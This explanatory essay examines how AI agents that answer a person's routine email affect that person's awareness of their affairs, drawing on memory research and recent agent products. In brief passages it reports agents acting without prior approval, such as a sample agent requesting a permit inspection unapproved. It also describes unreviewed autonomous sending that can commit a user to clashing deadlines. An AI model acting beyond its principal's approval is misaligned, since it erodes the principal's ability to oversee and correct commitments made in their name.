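# Situation awareness when AI agents answer a person's routine messages

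## What does a person learn by answering their own messages?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. With access to a mailbox, it can look up an old thread, write an answer and send it. Its principal is the person it acts for, who is responsible for what it says. Both terms come from law and economics, where supervision has long been difficult because the agent often knows more about the business at hand than the principal does. The same difficulty arises with AI agents.

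People learn much of what they know about their own affairs incidentally, while answering messages. For example, they learn that a client pays late by writing the third reminder. If an agent writes the reminders, the person may not know that the client pays late, and may need to know it when the agent offers that client sixty days' credit.

### Four degrees of delegation

An AI can help answer email under several arrangements, which leave the principal with very different amounts of work. In the least automated, the mail program suggests phrases, such as the end of a sentence or a short reply like "Thursday works for me", and the principal accepts them or keeps typing. Under draft-and-approve, the agent writes the whole reply and the principal approves it before it goes out. Under autonomous sending, the agent sends replies without prior approval and may or may not report afterward what it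 sent.

| Arrangement | What the principal still reads | What the principal still decides | What the principal still writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested phrases | Every message that gets a reply | What to answer, and whether the suggestion fits | Most of the reply |
| Draft-and-approve | The draft, and the incoming message if they open it | Whether the draft may go | Corrections |
| Autonomous sending with a report | The report | Whether to put something right afterwards | Nothing, unless a reply needs correcting |
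| Autonomous sending without a report | Nothing, unless they go looking | The standing instructions, in advance | Nothing |

A person can approve a draft without opening the message it answers, so draft-and-approve is a bigger step than it looks. It also blurs easily into the next arrangement, in which the agent acts first and reports afterward. Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page for the company's personal agent, includes a sample conversation with the owner of a small café business who is about to meet investors. The owner tells the agent to send one of them a slide deck, and the agent returns a finished email and asks, "Send from you?" A few lines earlier, the agent mentions that it has asked the county for a permit inspection on 6 or 7 November, and the conversation doesn't show the owner approving that request. Within a couple of minutes, the owner has gone from reading a report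 to approving a draft, probably without noticing any difference.

Some systems deliberately mix the arrangements. AgentMail, a company that provides mailboxes for agents, describes a design in which a language model drafts a reply and sets four risk flags, and ordinary code then checks the flags and the sender against a fixed policy. Routine replies can be sent without review. Replies that involve financial authority, sensitive content or an unknown contact wait until a person edits, approves or rejects them. The company also counts reading a log afterwards as a form of oversight, though it cannot prevent a reply from being sent.

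Nylas, which sells email tools to software developers, intends unreviewed sending for narrow, low-stakes mail such as order confirmations and scheduling acknowledgements. Even then, a copy normally stays in the sent folder, but nothing prompts the person it was sent for to look at it.

### Agents and email at the end of 2026

*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in theory read a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. Three large companies released personal agents of this kind within about six weeks. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse drafts and sends email once the user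 has authorised the job, and a separate agent called Sentinel watches for actions the user has not approved.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that keep working across a person's apps after the person closes the chat. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers worldwide could have one. One job the company suggests is spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts, which in practice is mostly correspondence.

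Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the agent sends a short brief each morning, monitors the connected apps through the day and messages the user only when something needs attention. So it also determines which messages the user hears about, regardless of who answers them.

By default, the companies' agents tend to ask before acting. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks permission before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything, including an email through Gmail or Outlook. But the user can often change the default. Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, became able to send from Gmail in August 2026. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude asks before sending each message unless the user has switched on Auto mode. In that mode, messages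 can go out without the user's approval unless an automated check flags them as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". For company accounts, the account's owner decides whether staff may skip the approvals. One setting can therefore change how much of their own mail people using the same product still see.

In *Blame My AI Agent*, technology writer Siegler (2026) describes his daily use of Muse, dots and Duet, which he has been testing side by side. Each gives him a morning summary of the key things in his inbox. At first he did not trust them and kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he has mostly stopped. He still rejects every reply the agents draft, because he wants to know what they are saying to people in his name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

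Siegler still writes his own messages but has handed over much of the reading, especially the judgment about which messages deserve to be read. His arrangement therefore does not fit the table above, which sorts delegation mainly by who writes. He risks errors of omission, such as the agent never passing on a message. He anticipates this problem and suggests that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" may become the new standard excuse.

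He is one enthusiast running three products at once, and figures for other people are scarce. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, a survey from Elon University, found that 65 per cent of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025, but that figure covers every kind of use. AI adds to the pressure to delegate by creating some of the messages that people want it to handle. Voorhees, in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, blames a "tidal wave" of AI-generated pitches for making his inbox much worse this year.

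### What knowing one's affairs consists of

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and systems, have a term for knowing what is going on: situation awareness. It has its roots in military aviation, and the engineer Mica Endsley gave it its first formal definition in 1988. (When AI researchers speak of a model's "situational awareness" they mean something else, namely the model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it.)

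Endsley's account of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot sees the fuel reading, understands that the fuel won't last to the destination in this headwind, and foresees having to divert in twenty minutes. In correspondence, perceiving is knowing who wrote and what about. Understanding is knowing what one has promised these people and how those promises affect one another. Projecting is knowing what will fall due and what will happen if it is late.

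Each level of situation awareness depends on the one below it, but a person can receive a conclusion without the facts that support it. In the Duet sample conversation, the agent tells the café owner that the espresso machine installation has slipped to 10 November, four days before the opening, and adds, "Tight, but it works." This gives the owner a projection, but to judge whether it is right, the owner would have to know what else must happen in those four days.

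Endsley's account also names automation as a major cause of poor awareness, because it turns people into monitors, a job they do badly. Human factors researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. Critics fairly complain that the concept of situation awareness invites circular explanations, in which an operator made a mistake because she had lost awareness, and the mistake is the proof that she had lost it. Researchers studying correspondence can avoid this by asking a person on Friday what they have promised for next week and comparing the answer with their sent mail, before any mistake has come to light. They can then measure knowledge and error-catching separately and test whether one depends on the other.

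### A translator and her forty routine messages

Suppose a self-employed translator gets 50 messages each working day. Ten need her attention because they involve quotes for new clients, complaints, or questions about the meaning of a text. The other 40 are routine, and an agent answers them. Suppose also that one in 200 of the agent's replies is wrong. The agent writes 200 replies in a five-day week, so she can expect about one wrong reply a week, or about 48 in a working year of 48 weeks. The agent writes the same number of wrong replies whether she approves each draft or lets it send them on its own.

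Before she had the agent, a typical morning might have included these exchanges.

An agency asks a freelancer whether she can deliver 3,000 words on Thursday instead of Friday. She checks her week and replies that she can. By checking, she has learned that Wednesday is now full and that a museum catalogue is also due on Thursday.

A client's accounts department asks her to resend her March invoice with a purchase order number on it. She adds the number and sends it. With the invoice open, she notices that it is seven weeks old and remembers that the same department asked for the same thing in the winter. Next time she will ask for the number before she starts work.

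A third client confirms that a brochure has arrived and mentions in the last line that it goes to the printer on the 20th. The translator answers, "Glad it reached you." Her reply doesn't use the date, but if she finds a mistake in her translation on the 18th, she will know to call the client before the brochure is printed.

A competent agent could have written all three replies, perhaps faster and more politely, and the clients would have had what they asked for. But she would not have learned that Wednesday was full, that the accounts department was slow, or what the printer's date was, none of which she was trying to learn. Still, she learned nothing she would miss from most of the forty messages, and it is unclear how much of the rest she would have remembered a week later.

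Now suppose the museum has phoned the translator and moved the catalogue forward to Tuesday. The call left no trace in her mailbox or calendar, so when another client asks for a rush job on Tuesday, the agent finds the day free and accepts. This is a silent error, a mistake with no visible sign of failure. The reply is courteous, goes to the right person and agrees with every record the agent can see. Only the translator could catch the mistake, and she would have to see the reply and remember the call.

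### Losing awareness and losing skill

People who dislike the idea of an agent answering for them often worry about both failures of supervision and loss of skill. Moore (2026), in *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, collected reactions to Claude's new ability to send emails from Gmail. The user quoted in the headline feared that Claude would expose costs or another client's intellectual property, which would be a failure of supervision, but also wanted to keep "our brains working", which is a concern about skill. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 per cent of language-model users said that they were growing too dependent on the models for answers, "rather than thinking for themselves", which is also closer to a concern about skill.

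A person can lose awareness of their affairs and skill at writing messages independently. After three months' leave the translator would write as good a letter as ever but have no idea what was in her inbox. A clumsy writer who answers every message personally may know exactly where things stand. The two losses probably also happen at different speeds. A week away is enough to put someone out of touch, and an afternoon's reading may repair it, while the ability to refuse tactfully presumably fades over years and comes back only with practice. Awareness is what matters for catching the Tuesday mistake, since the translator could have seen that she was not free even if she had forgotten how to write a graceful email.

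### From fewer replies to missed errors

The case against delegating routine mail depends on a chain of effects. The translator reads and writes less, so she knows less about her affairs. Knowing less, she finds less to wonder about and checks fewer of the agent's replies. With fewer checks, she catches fewer of the errors. The last part can be put as a product:

errors caught = errors made × share of replies checked × share of errors recognised when checked

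Suppose she checks half the replies, picked at random, and recognises half of the errors in them. She then catches 12 of the year's 48 errors. If both shares fall to a quarter, she catches three. Her knowledge may affect both shares, because it can prompt her to check a reply and gives her something to compare it with. A modest loss of awareness could therefore do more damage than it first appears to. Making her check every reply would not be enough by itself, because if she had forgotten the museum's call, she could read the acceptance for Tuesday twice and still approve it.

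None of these effects is certain. She may read less and lose little if a good summary includes what mattered. Her checking may decline because the agent is nearly always right, which researchers call automation complacency, rather than because she knows less. The first effect could even be reversed. At fifty messages a day she was surely missing things, and an agent that reads every message might have told her about the unpaid invoice in week five. Siegler reports something similar. Without being asked, his agent began to tell him which answers he was still waiting for before he could get on with other work.

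## Do people remember a reply better when they write it themselves?

People usually remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read. This matters for a translator who reads and approves her agent's drafts. If she remembered those replies as well as ones she wrote, approving drafts would barely reduce her awareness of her affairs, and she would only need to worry about replies the agent sends without her approval. Psychologists have compared reading with producing since the 1970s, first with single words and recently with ideas, essays and computer code that people make with a chatbot. The advantage of producing is moderate, and most of the material in the experiments is very different from a two-line email about an invoice.

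### The generation effect

Slamecka and Graf (1978) named this advantage in *The Generation Effect*. They wanted to compare words that people think of with words that people only read. Someone who can choose any word may choose one that they find easy to remember, so they used a task with only one likely answer. In the generate condition, a student got a rule, such as "synonym", and a card showing "rapid" and the letter f, and said "rapid, fast". In the read condition, the card showed both words and the student read them aloud. In both conditions, students said each word once, and those who were timed had four seconds per card, so extra practice cannot explain the result.

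In the first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards each and then had to pick out the words they had met from sets of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right. The effect also appeared in four more experiments, including when students did not know about the test in advance and when they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. In the last experiment, students saw one word of a rhyming pair and tried to supply its partner. They recalled 68 per cent of the partners they had generated and 61 per cent of those they had read.

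Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the cue, the word on the card that the student had to work from. In correspondence, the incoming email is a kind of cue and the reply is what the person generates. With rhyming pairs, generating a word helped students recognise that word but not the cue, even though they had to read the cue to find the rhyme. By analogy, the translator who types "Glad it reached you" may remember acknowledging the delivery and still forget that the brochure goes to the printer on the 20th. In the recall experiment, students recalled 53 per cent of the cues when they had generated the partner word and 51 per cent when they had read it, but the data could not establish that generating helped memory for cues less than memory for partners.

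### How large the advantage is

*The generation effect* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that people remembered material they generated better than material they read, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If memory scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generates does better than about 66 per cent of those who read. A 2020 meta-analysis of 126 articles put the advantage at roughly 10 percentage points. Larger samples tended to produce smaller advantages, and the projected advantage for an infinitely large sample was 8 points. Schindler (2023) found an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations for people learning from connected prose, and extra study time did not account for it.

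The effect is larger when people are not trying to memorise anything and when more than a day passes before the test. Both conditions are normal in email, where people don't usually reply to a routine message in order to remember it. The effect is smaller when people type or write a word than when they say it aloud. It also shrinks with long lists, which is relevant to the translator, who answers 200 routine messages a week.

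In the 2020 meta-analysis, people also recalled more when the task gave them more freedom, although freedom made no difference on recognition tests. A student who must give the opposite of "open", beginning with "cl", has one possible answer, for example, while a student who may respond to "open" with anything has hundreds. Routine replies allow freedom in wording but seldom in content, since the translator either can deliver on Thursday or can't. A reply to an angry client leaves her much more to work out, but it is one of the ten messages she still answers herself. People may therefore be delegating the messages that they would have gained least from writing.

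Experiments can also exaggerate the effect. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) warned that it looks too large when the same people both generate and read material, partly because they attend to the two kinds differently. Consistent with this, the 2020 meta-analysis found an advantage of about 14 points when the same people did both and 7 when different people did each. Someone who writes some replies and approves others does both, and may well remember her own replies partly at the expense of the agent's drafts. For someone who has handed over all her routine mail, 7 points is probably the better estimate.

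### Why producing something helps

Effort does not explain the memory advantage well. Studies that compared hard generation tasks with easy ones found nearly the same advantage, 17 points for the hard tasks and 18 for the easy ones. Meaning seems to matter more, since people gain nothing from generating nonsense words. The best-supported explanation is that producing a word both makes it more distinctive in memory and strengthens its connection to whatever prompted it. Hirshman and Bjork argued that both effects must be at work, because no single mechanism could explain how the advantage varied between recall with a cue and recall without one. If they are right, writing a reply should also strengthen its connection to the message it answers, which would be more encouraging for the translator than the experiment with rhymes.

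She also needs to remember whom she was dealing with, and generating a reply may make that harder. Jurica and Shimamura (1999), in *Monitoring item and source information*, simulated a conversation in which people answered questions or read statements from three faces on a screen. People remembered the items better when they had generated answers, but were worse at remembering which face went with each item. A freelancer with this problem would remember promising 3,000 words by Thursday but be unsure which agency was expecting them. Geghman and Multhaup (2004), in *How generation affects source memory*, objected that Jurica and Shimamura had never tested people on the items they generated. Across all the experiments in the 2020 meta-analysis, generating improved memory for circumstances connected with meaning, such as the source of a word, by 8 points. Reading was better for visual details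 such as the colour of the type, which would be little help to her in keeping track of her promises.

### The AI Memory Gap

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of someone approving drafts. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five ideas for each problem, in one to three words, and later explained each idea in a sentence. They wrote half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone and used a chatbot for the rest, so that every participant worked in all four combinations.

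When participants used the chatbot, they had to copy and paste its text into the form. They could delete parts of it but not type anything of their own. A week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth of participants had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

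| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered working on it | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | About 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are model estimates for a typical participant. The plain average for remembering one's own items was 86.9 per cent across all four combinations.

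The column for remembering the work measures item memory, which is memory for having met or worked on something at all. Item memory was worst when the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence. Participants then failed to recognise about 12 items in 100, compared with about 2 in 100 when they had done everything themselves. The odds of remembering, meaning the number of items remembered for each one forgotten, were 8.15 times as high when participants had done everything themselves (about 59 to 1 instead of 7 to 1).

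Recognition is an easy test, however, and people can pass it without remembering much. Participants also claimed to remember working on 27 per cent of the sentences they had never seen. For unseen sentences about a problem they had worked on, the figure was 39 per cent, even though Zindulka and colleagues had put a proper name into each of these sentences to make it distinctive. Routine emails are much more alike than these sentences were. If someone asks the translator whether she agreed to move a deadline, she may feel sure that she did because she has agreed to move so many others.

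The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of deciding what to say from the benefit of putting it into words. Participants seem to have remembered more when they wrote the sentence than when they supplied only the idea, but the test favoured those who had written the sentence because it showed them the sentence and not the idea.

### Whose idea was it?

Source memory, or remembering where something came from, suffered much more than item memory. When participants had explained a chatbot's idea in their own words, they identified its source correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They mostly thought the idea was their own. Similarly, if an agent suggests that the translator offer a discount and she types out the offer herself, she may believe a week later that the discount was her idea.

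When participants supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they correctly identified the idea's source 64 per cent of the time. A person does roughly the same thing when she tells an agent "yes, but not before Friday" and lets it write the email. She will probably remember the exchange but may not remember who chose Friday. Misremembering the source can distort her opinion of the agent. If she mistakes its bad suggestion for her own, she has no reason to check its next one more closely, and if she blames it for her own mistake, she may start checking the wrong things.

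Participants' source memory was poor, and they overestimated it. At the end of the experiment, their estimates of how often they had been right were too high by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Their estimates for ideas were almost unrelated to their accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest when participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea. Their average confidence was then 80 out of 100, but they were right less than two times in five. So a principal who feels certain that she decided something herself would do well to check the record, although an agent's records can contain false entries too.

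All these participants asked the chatbot for text, chose what to use and pasted it into the form, which is probably more work than glancing at a draft and pressing "approve". The 87.9 per cent is therefore an optimistic figure for draft-and-approve. It is of very little use for judging autonomous sending, which doesn't require the person to look at the reply at all. Zindulka and colleagues did not test AI that makes decisions on its own, but they expect people to remember still less of its work. That seems certain for a principal who never opens the sent folder, because she cannot recognise a reply she has never seen.

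### Essays that their writers could not quote

Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab reported a more striking loss of memory in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They had 54 people write essays over three sessions, with 18 each using a language model, a search engine or neither. Those using a language model were significantly worse than both other groups at quoting their own essays. They also felt less ownership of the essays, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connections between regions. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who went from using the model to writing without it did not fully recover.

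The study by Kosmyna and colleagues quickly became famous, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about email. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, still cites it as a preprint. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also found a contradiction in the study's account of the fourth session. In the results section, people who had stopped using the model quoted more accurately than those who had just started using it, but the discussion reports the opposite.

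The more serious criticism is that people can understand and remember an argument without being able to quote a line of it. A language model may also write more complicated sentences than a student does, and these are harder to repeat. According to Stanković and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but reported no results for that question. The translator can likewise forget the wording of her email, as long as she knows she has promised the agency 3,000 words for Thursday.

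The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the people who had no help, so outside help did not in itself harm memory for the text. People who looked things up still had to write the sentences themselves, so this result fits the generation effect. However, with 18 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

### Programmers who could not explain their code

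In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding rather than the ability to quote. According to Anthropic, which published the trial, one aim was to find out whether people who use AI understand less of the code they have just written. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year (InfoQ, 2026). They completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then took a quiz. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks.

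Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that people with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap, about three quarters of a standard deviation, is larger than the usual generation effect, and on average the assistant did not make people significantly faster. The group without AI also ran into more errors, which The Decoder suggests helped them understand the library. Similarly, when a client writes back "no, the other Thursday", the translator learns something about the client and her own diary, but only if she reads the correction herself.

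Among the people who had the assistant, those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the curious ones might have done better anyway, so the difference does not prove that asking questions protects understanding.

Other trials show that AI assistance need not reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. It went mainly to people who had the assistant explain things, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. The review also describes a set of trials with 1,222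 participants in total, in which assistance harmed later performance without AI, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Again, people had chosen how to use the AI, but the pattern does recur.

All of these people were learning something new, whereas the translator already knows how to answer an invoice query. The programming trial is still relevant to her awareness of her affairs as well as to her skill, because the quiz covered material that participants had used shortly before. Many had delivered working code without learning how it worked. Similarly, a principal might approve a good reply without taking in what it commits her to.

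### How much of this applies to a two-line reply

The laboratory advantage in memory for the items themselves is 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on how it is measured. If all of it carried over to the translator's mail, then with 40 routine messages a day she would remember three to five more replies by writing them than by carefully reading the agent's drafts. Most of these would concern minor matters, such as a brochure that arrived safely. Over a month, that would come to 60 to 100 replies, and a few might contain a promise or a date that she later needs.

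The true number may be smaller, because people may forget routine replies even when they write them. The participants in *The AI Memory Gap* spent 75 minutes on 40 ideas and sentences, or nearly two minutes on each. The translator may spend fifteen seconds on "Glad it reached you". If she would have forgotten it by Friday anyway, having the agent write it makes no difference to what she remembers then. Experiments on single words, or on essays that took people a whole session to write, cannot settle this. Someone would have to test how well people remember their own sent mail a week later, comparing the replies they wrote with the replies they approved.

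Most of these experiments do not measure what people lose when they no longer look up the information for a reply. When the agency asked about Thursday, the translator looked at her week and learned that Wednesday was full before she typed anything. An agent that answers the agency also checks the calendar for her. In the classic experiments on the generation effect, both groups have all the information in front of them and differ only in whether they produce the answer themselves. The programming trial is probably the closest match, because people who had the AI write their code skipped working out the solution as well as typing it. If routine mail is similar, she may lose more by not looking things up than by not writing, and checking her week before she approves the draft could prevent some of that loss.

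A person who reads the agent's drafts probably remembers most of what she would have remembered from writing them. Students in Slamecka and Graf's study recalled 61 per cent of the rhymes they had only read and 68 per cent of those they had produced. She is likely to lose more when she stops reading the drafts. Experiments on the generation effect don't measure that loss, because they always compare writing with reading, never with not seeing the words.

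Whether writing emails improves memory for them hardly matters for the museum catalogue error, because the translator took the museum's call herself. But to catch the error, she has to think of that call when she reads the agent's reply. If she had answered the client herself, she would have had to think about Tuesday before saying yes.

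## What happens to memory when something else keeps the record?

The translator already relies on her mail program to store her messages and on her calendar to hold her deadlines. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a file or a device, to reduce mental work. An agent takes this further because it also finds and uses the old messages. How much she loses depends on what she still remembers of the things she hands over, and on whether she can get the rest back when she needs it.

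### Why people offload

Risko and Gilbert (2016) define cognitive offloading as any physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding, such as writing a shopping list. People tend to offload when they expect the external record to be available later and to be better than their own memory. They also weigh the effort of using the record against the effort of remembering, and a very small amount of effort can change their choice.

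Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked 172 students to copy patterns of 12 everyday objects on a tablet. The students could not see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to memorise several objects at once or keep switching back. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they opened the original. They opened it 2.3 times per pattern on average, compared with 3.6 times for those who could open it immediately.

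Students who could look back freely did so more often and finished a pattern faster, in 49 seconds instead of 55, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. They made no more errors. But in a surprise test at the end, they put only 5.9 of the 12 objects back in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait. If a two-second wait makes people rely more on their memory, an agent that finds any message on request probably makes them rely on their memory less.

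In a third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made half the students copy one object at a time, so they had almost nothing to hold in mind. They also warned half the students about the memory test.

| How students copied | Warned about the test? | Objects placed correctly, out of 12 | Time per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 4.7 | 43 seconds |
| As they liked | Yes | 5.2 | 45 seconds |
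| One object at a time | No | 1.8 | 35 seconds |
| One object at a time | Yes | 4.2 | 45 seconds |

Approving drafts can be rather like copying one object at a time. Each draft comes with everything the translator needs to deal with it, so she keeps little in mind from one message to the next. The warned students recovered most of what they would otherwise have lost, which suggests that she could too if she read the drafts intending to remember them. However, they took ten seconds longer over each pattern than the unwarned students who copied in the same way, and she would likewise lose some of the time that the agent saves her.

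### Taking the list away

In the standard experiment on offloading, participants see words one at a time and write each one down. For the first few lists, they can consult what they wrote during the test, so they learn to trust it. Before the final list, the experimenters tell half of the participants that they won't be able to consult it and say nothing to the rest. Neither group is then allowed to use the list during the test. Both groups have seen and written the same words, so any difference in memory comes from whether they expected to have the list.

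Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, ran this experiment twice, with 40 students each time. The final list had 48 words, six from each of eight categories, in random order. In the first experiment, students who knew they would lose the list recognised 85 per cent of its words and mistook 11 per cent of new words for old ones. Students who had trusted the list recognised 68 per cent of its words and mistook 20 per cent of new ones. The second experiment gave nearly the same figures.

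When the students had to recall the words unprompted, those who had trusted the list remembered words from fewer categories and were less likely to recall words from the same category together. They had therefore lost some of the links between words as well as the words themselves. In the translator's mail, a link might be that the late payment, the missing order number and a request for credit all came from one client. She could vaguely remember each message and still not understand her position with that client.

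Other researchers have found that links between items survive offloading. *The gist of it* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2021) reported six experiments in which offloading did not reduce the advantage people get from a list of related words. Magen and Tomer-Offen point out that these lists had only 10 to 15 words from a single category, which makes the connection hard to miss. A mailbox is more like the list Magen and Tomer-Offen used, because messages from many clients arrive in no useful order.

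Offloading can also add memories of things that never happened. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, used lists of words that all suggest one missing word, as "bed", "rest" and "awake" suggest "sleep". In three experiments, people who expected to have their lists at the test recalled fewer of the listed words and were more likely to recall the missing one. They seem to have remembered the general idea but not the particular words. Similarly, if an agency nearly always asks for delivery on Friday, the translator may remember a Friday deadline when the agent agreed to Wednesday.

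An agent would probably impair the translator's memory less than the word-list experiments suggest, though. *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) examined the usual explanation for the loss, which is that people who expect to have a record don't make a deliberate effort to memorise. The translator never tried to memorise her routine mail, which the mail program was already saving, so she has little of that effort to withdraw. The surprise test with the 12 objects is a better guide because no one was trying to learn anything, and the gap was about 10 percentage points. But neither these experiments nor those on the generation effect measure what she loses when the agent sends replies that she never sees.

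### When reminders fail to appear

Much of what the translator has to remember is what she must do later, such as deliver a catalogue on Thursday. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) studied what happens to intentions like this when people can count on a reminder. They had 320 students decide whether strings of letters were real words. Whenever one of four target words appeared, the students also had to press the space bar and then type the word paired with it, such as "manor" for "dune".

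One group never had reminders. In the first session, the other two groups saw the word pairs at the top of the screen when they needed them. Before the second session, the experimenters told one of these two groups that the reminders would certainly appear again, and the other that there was a 50 per cent chance. Before any target word could appear, the experimenters interrupted the students several times to ask what they were thinking about.

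During the first session, students who expected reminders thought about the word pairs as often as students who did not, so they were relying on memory as well as the screen. In the second session, after one session of reliable reminders, students who felt sure of getting them thought about the pairs at about 15 per cent of the interruptions and concentrated on the main task instead. The figure was about 40 per cent for students who had no reminders and about 31 per cent for those who had been given even odds of getting them.

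Half the students then did not get the promised reminders. Those who had felt sure of getting them responded correctly to 15 per cent of the targets, compared with 29 per cent for students who had never had reminders. Dupre and Ball call this difference suggestive, because the results were only 2.78 times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. They have much stronger evidence that people thought less about the pairs.

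When the reminders did appear, students who felt sure of them got 76 per cent right, and those without reminders got 24 per cent. On these figures, reminders would have to fail about four times in five before people did worse with them than without. So the translator should let the agent remind her of most of her deadlines.

The museum's phone call is an exception, because nothing recorded it. If she realises this, she has good reason to remember the new deadline or write it down. But the catalogue was already in her calendar for Thursday, and after months of prompt reminders she may assume that the agent is keeping track of it.

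### The "Google effect" and its replications

The best-known evidence that people forget what they save comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one of its four experiments, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, some believing it would save the statements and others believing it would erase them. Those who believed the statements would be erased remembered more of them, whether or not they had been asked to remember them.

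In 2018, Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper as part of a large replication project. In the original experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to indicate the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were especially slow to respond to words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking about looking up the answers. Camerer and colleagues tested 104 people and then enlarged the sample to 234, but found no significant slowing at either stage.

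Sparrow objected to several details of the new version, including that participants had seen the same words repeatedly and that some of the computer terms dated from 2006, when she ran the original. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed the design to meet her objections and still found no sign of the effect among the 89 people in his analysis. There is now little reason to think that a hard question automatically turns people's minds to the internet, but neither replication tested whether people remember what they save.

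Schooler and Storm (2021) tested this in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*. In two experiments, people remembered deleted information better than saved information, and in the second the result held across ten trivia topics. But the difference appeared only after a practice round had shown them that saving worked. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, they remembered saved and deleted information about equally well. The results support the memory finding, but only for records people have reason to trust, so the translator is likely to remember less about her affairs once her agent has proved dependable.

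### What people gain by forgetting

Saving information on a computer can help people remember other information. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, an early version of research they published in 2015, Stone and Storm asked 20 students to study two files of ten nouns each. Students either saved the first file or closed it without saving before they opened the second. They recalled 43 per cent of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33 per cent when they had not. Saving probably helped because they could stop keeping the first list in mind while they learned the second.

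The benefit doesn't depend on computers. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, repeated the experiment on paper with 50 students, who either filed the first list in a folder or shredded it. They remembered 3.9 of the next ten words after filing the list and 3.3 after shredding it.

This is a good argument for delegation. The translator still answers ten demanding messages a day herself, and she may remember them better if she can stop thinking about the other forty. A gain of 6 to 10 percentage points is close to what she might lose by no longer writing the routine replies, and it would be on messages that matter more. But Stone and Storm found no benefit when the first list had only two words or when saving was unreliable. Many routine messages may contain too little to interfere with her memory of the demanding ones. She also has to trust the agent to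 get the benefit, and trusting it makes her remember less of what it handles.

In *Responsible remembering*, Murphy (2024) treats selective forgetting as part of a good memory. People encounter more information than they can remember, so they do best to focus on what would have serious consequences if forgotten. Murphy describes an experiment in which participants learned which foods various children liked, disliked or were allergic to. When participants had to consider how important each fact was, they remembered the allergies best. In a follow-up, participants also chose to spend more time studying the allergies.

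On this view, the translator is right to forget that a brochure arrived safely. But people have to see a piece of information before they can judge its importance. Everyone in the experiments saw the allergies, but if the agent answers the message about the brochure, the translator never gets to decide whether the print date is worth remembering. She might have decided wrongly anyway, since the date matters only if she later finds a mistake.

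### Knowing who knows

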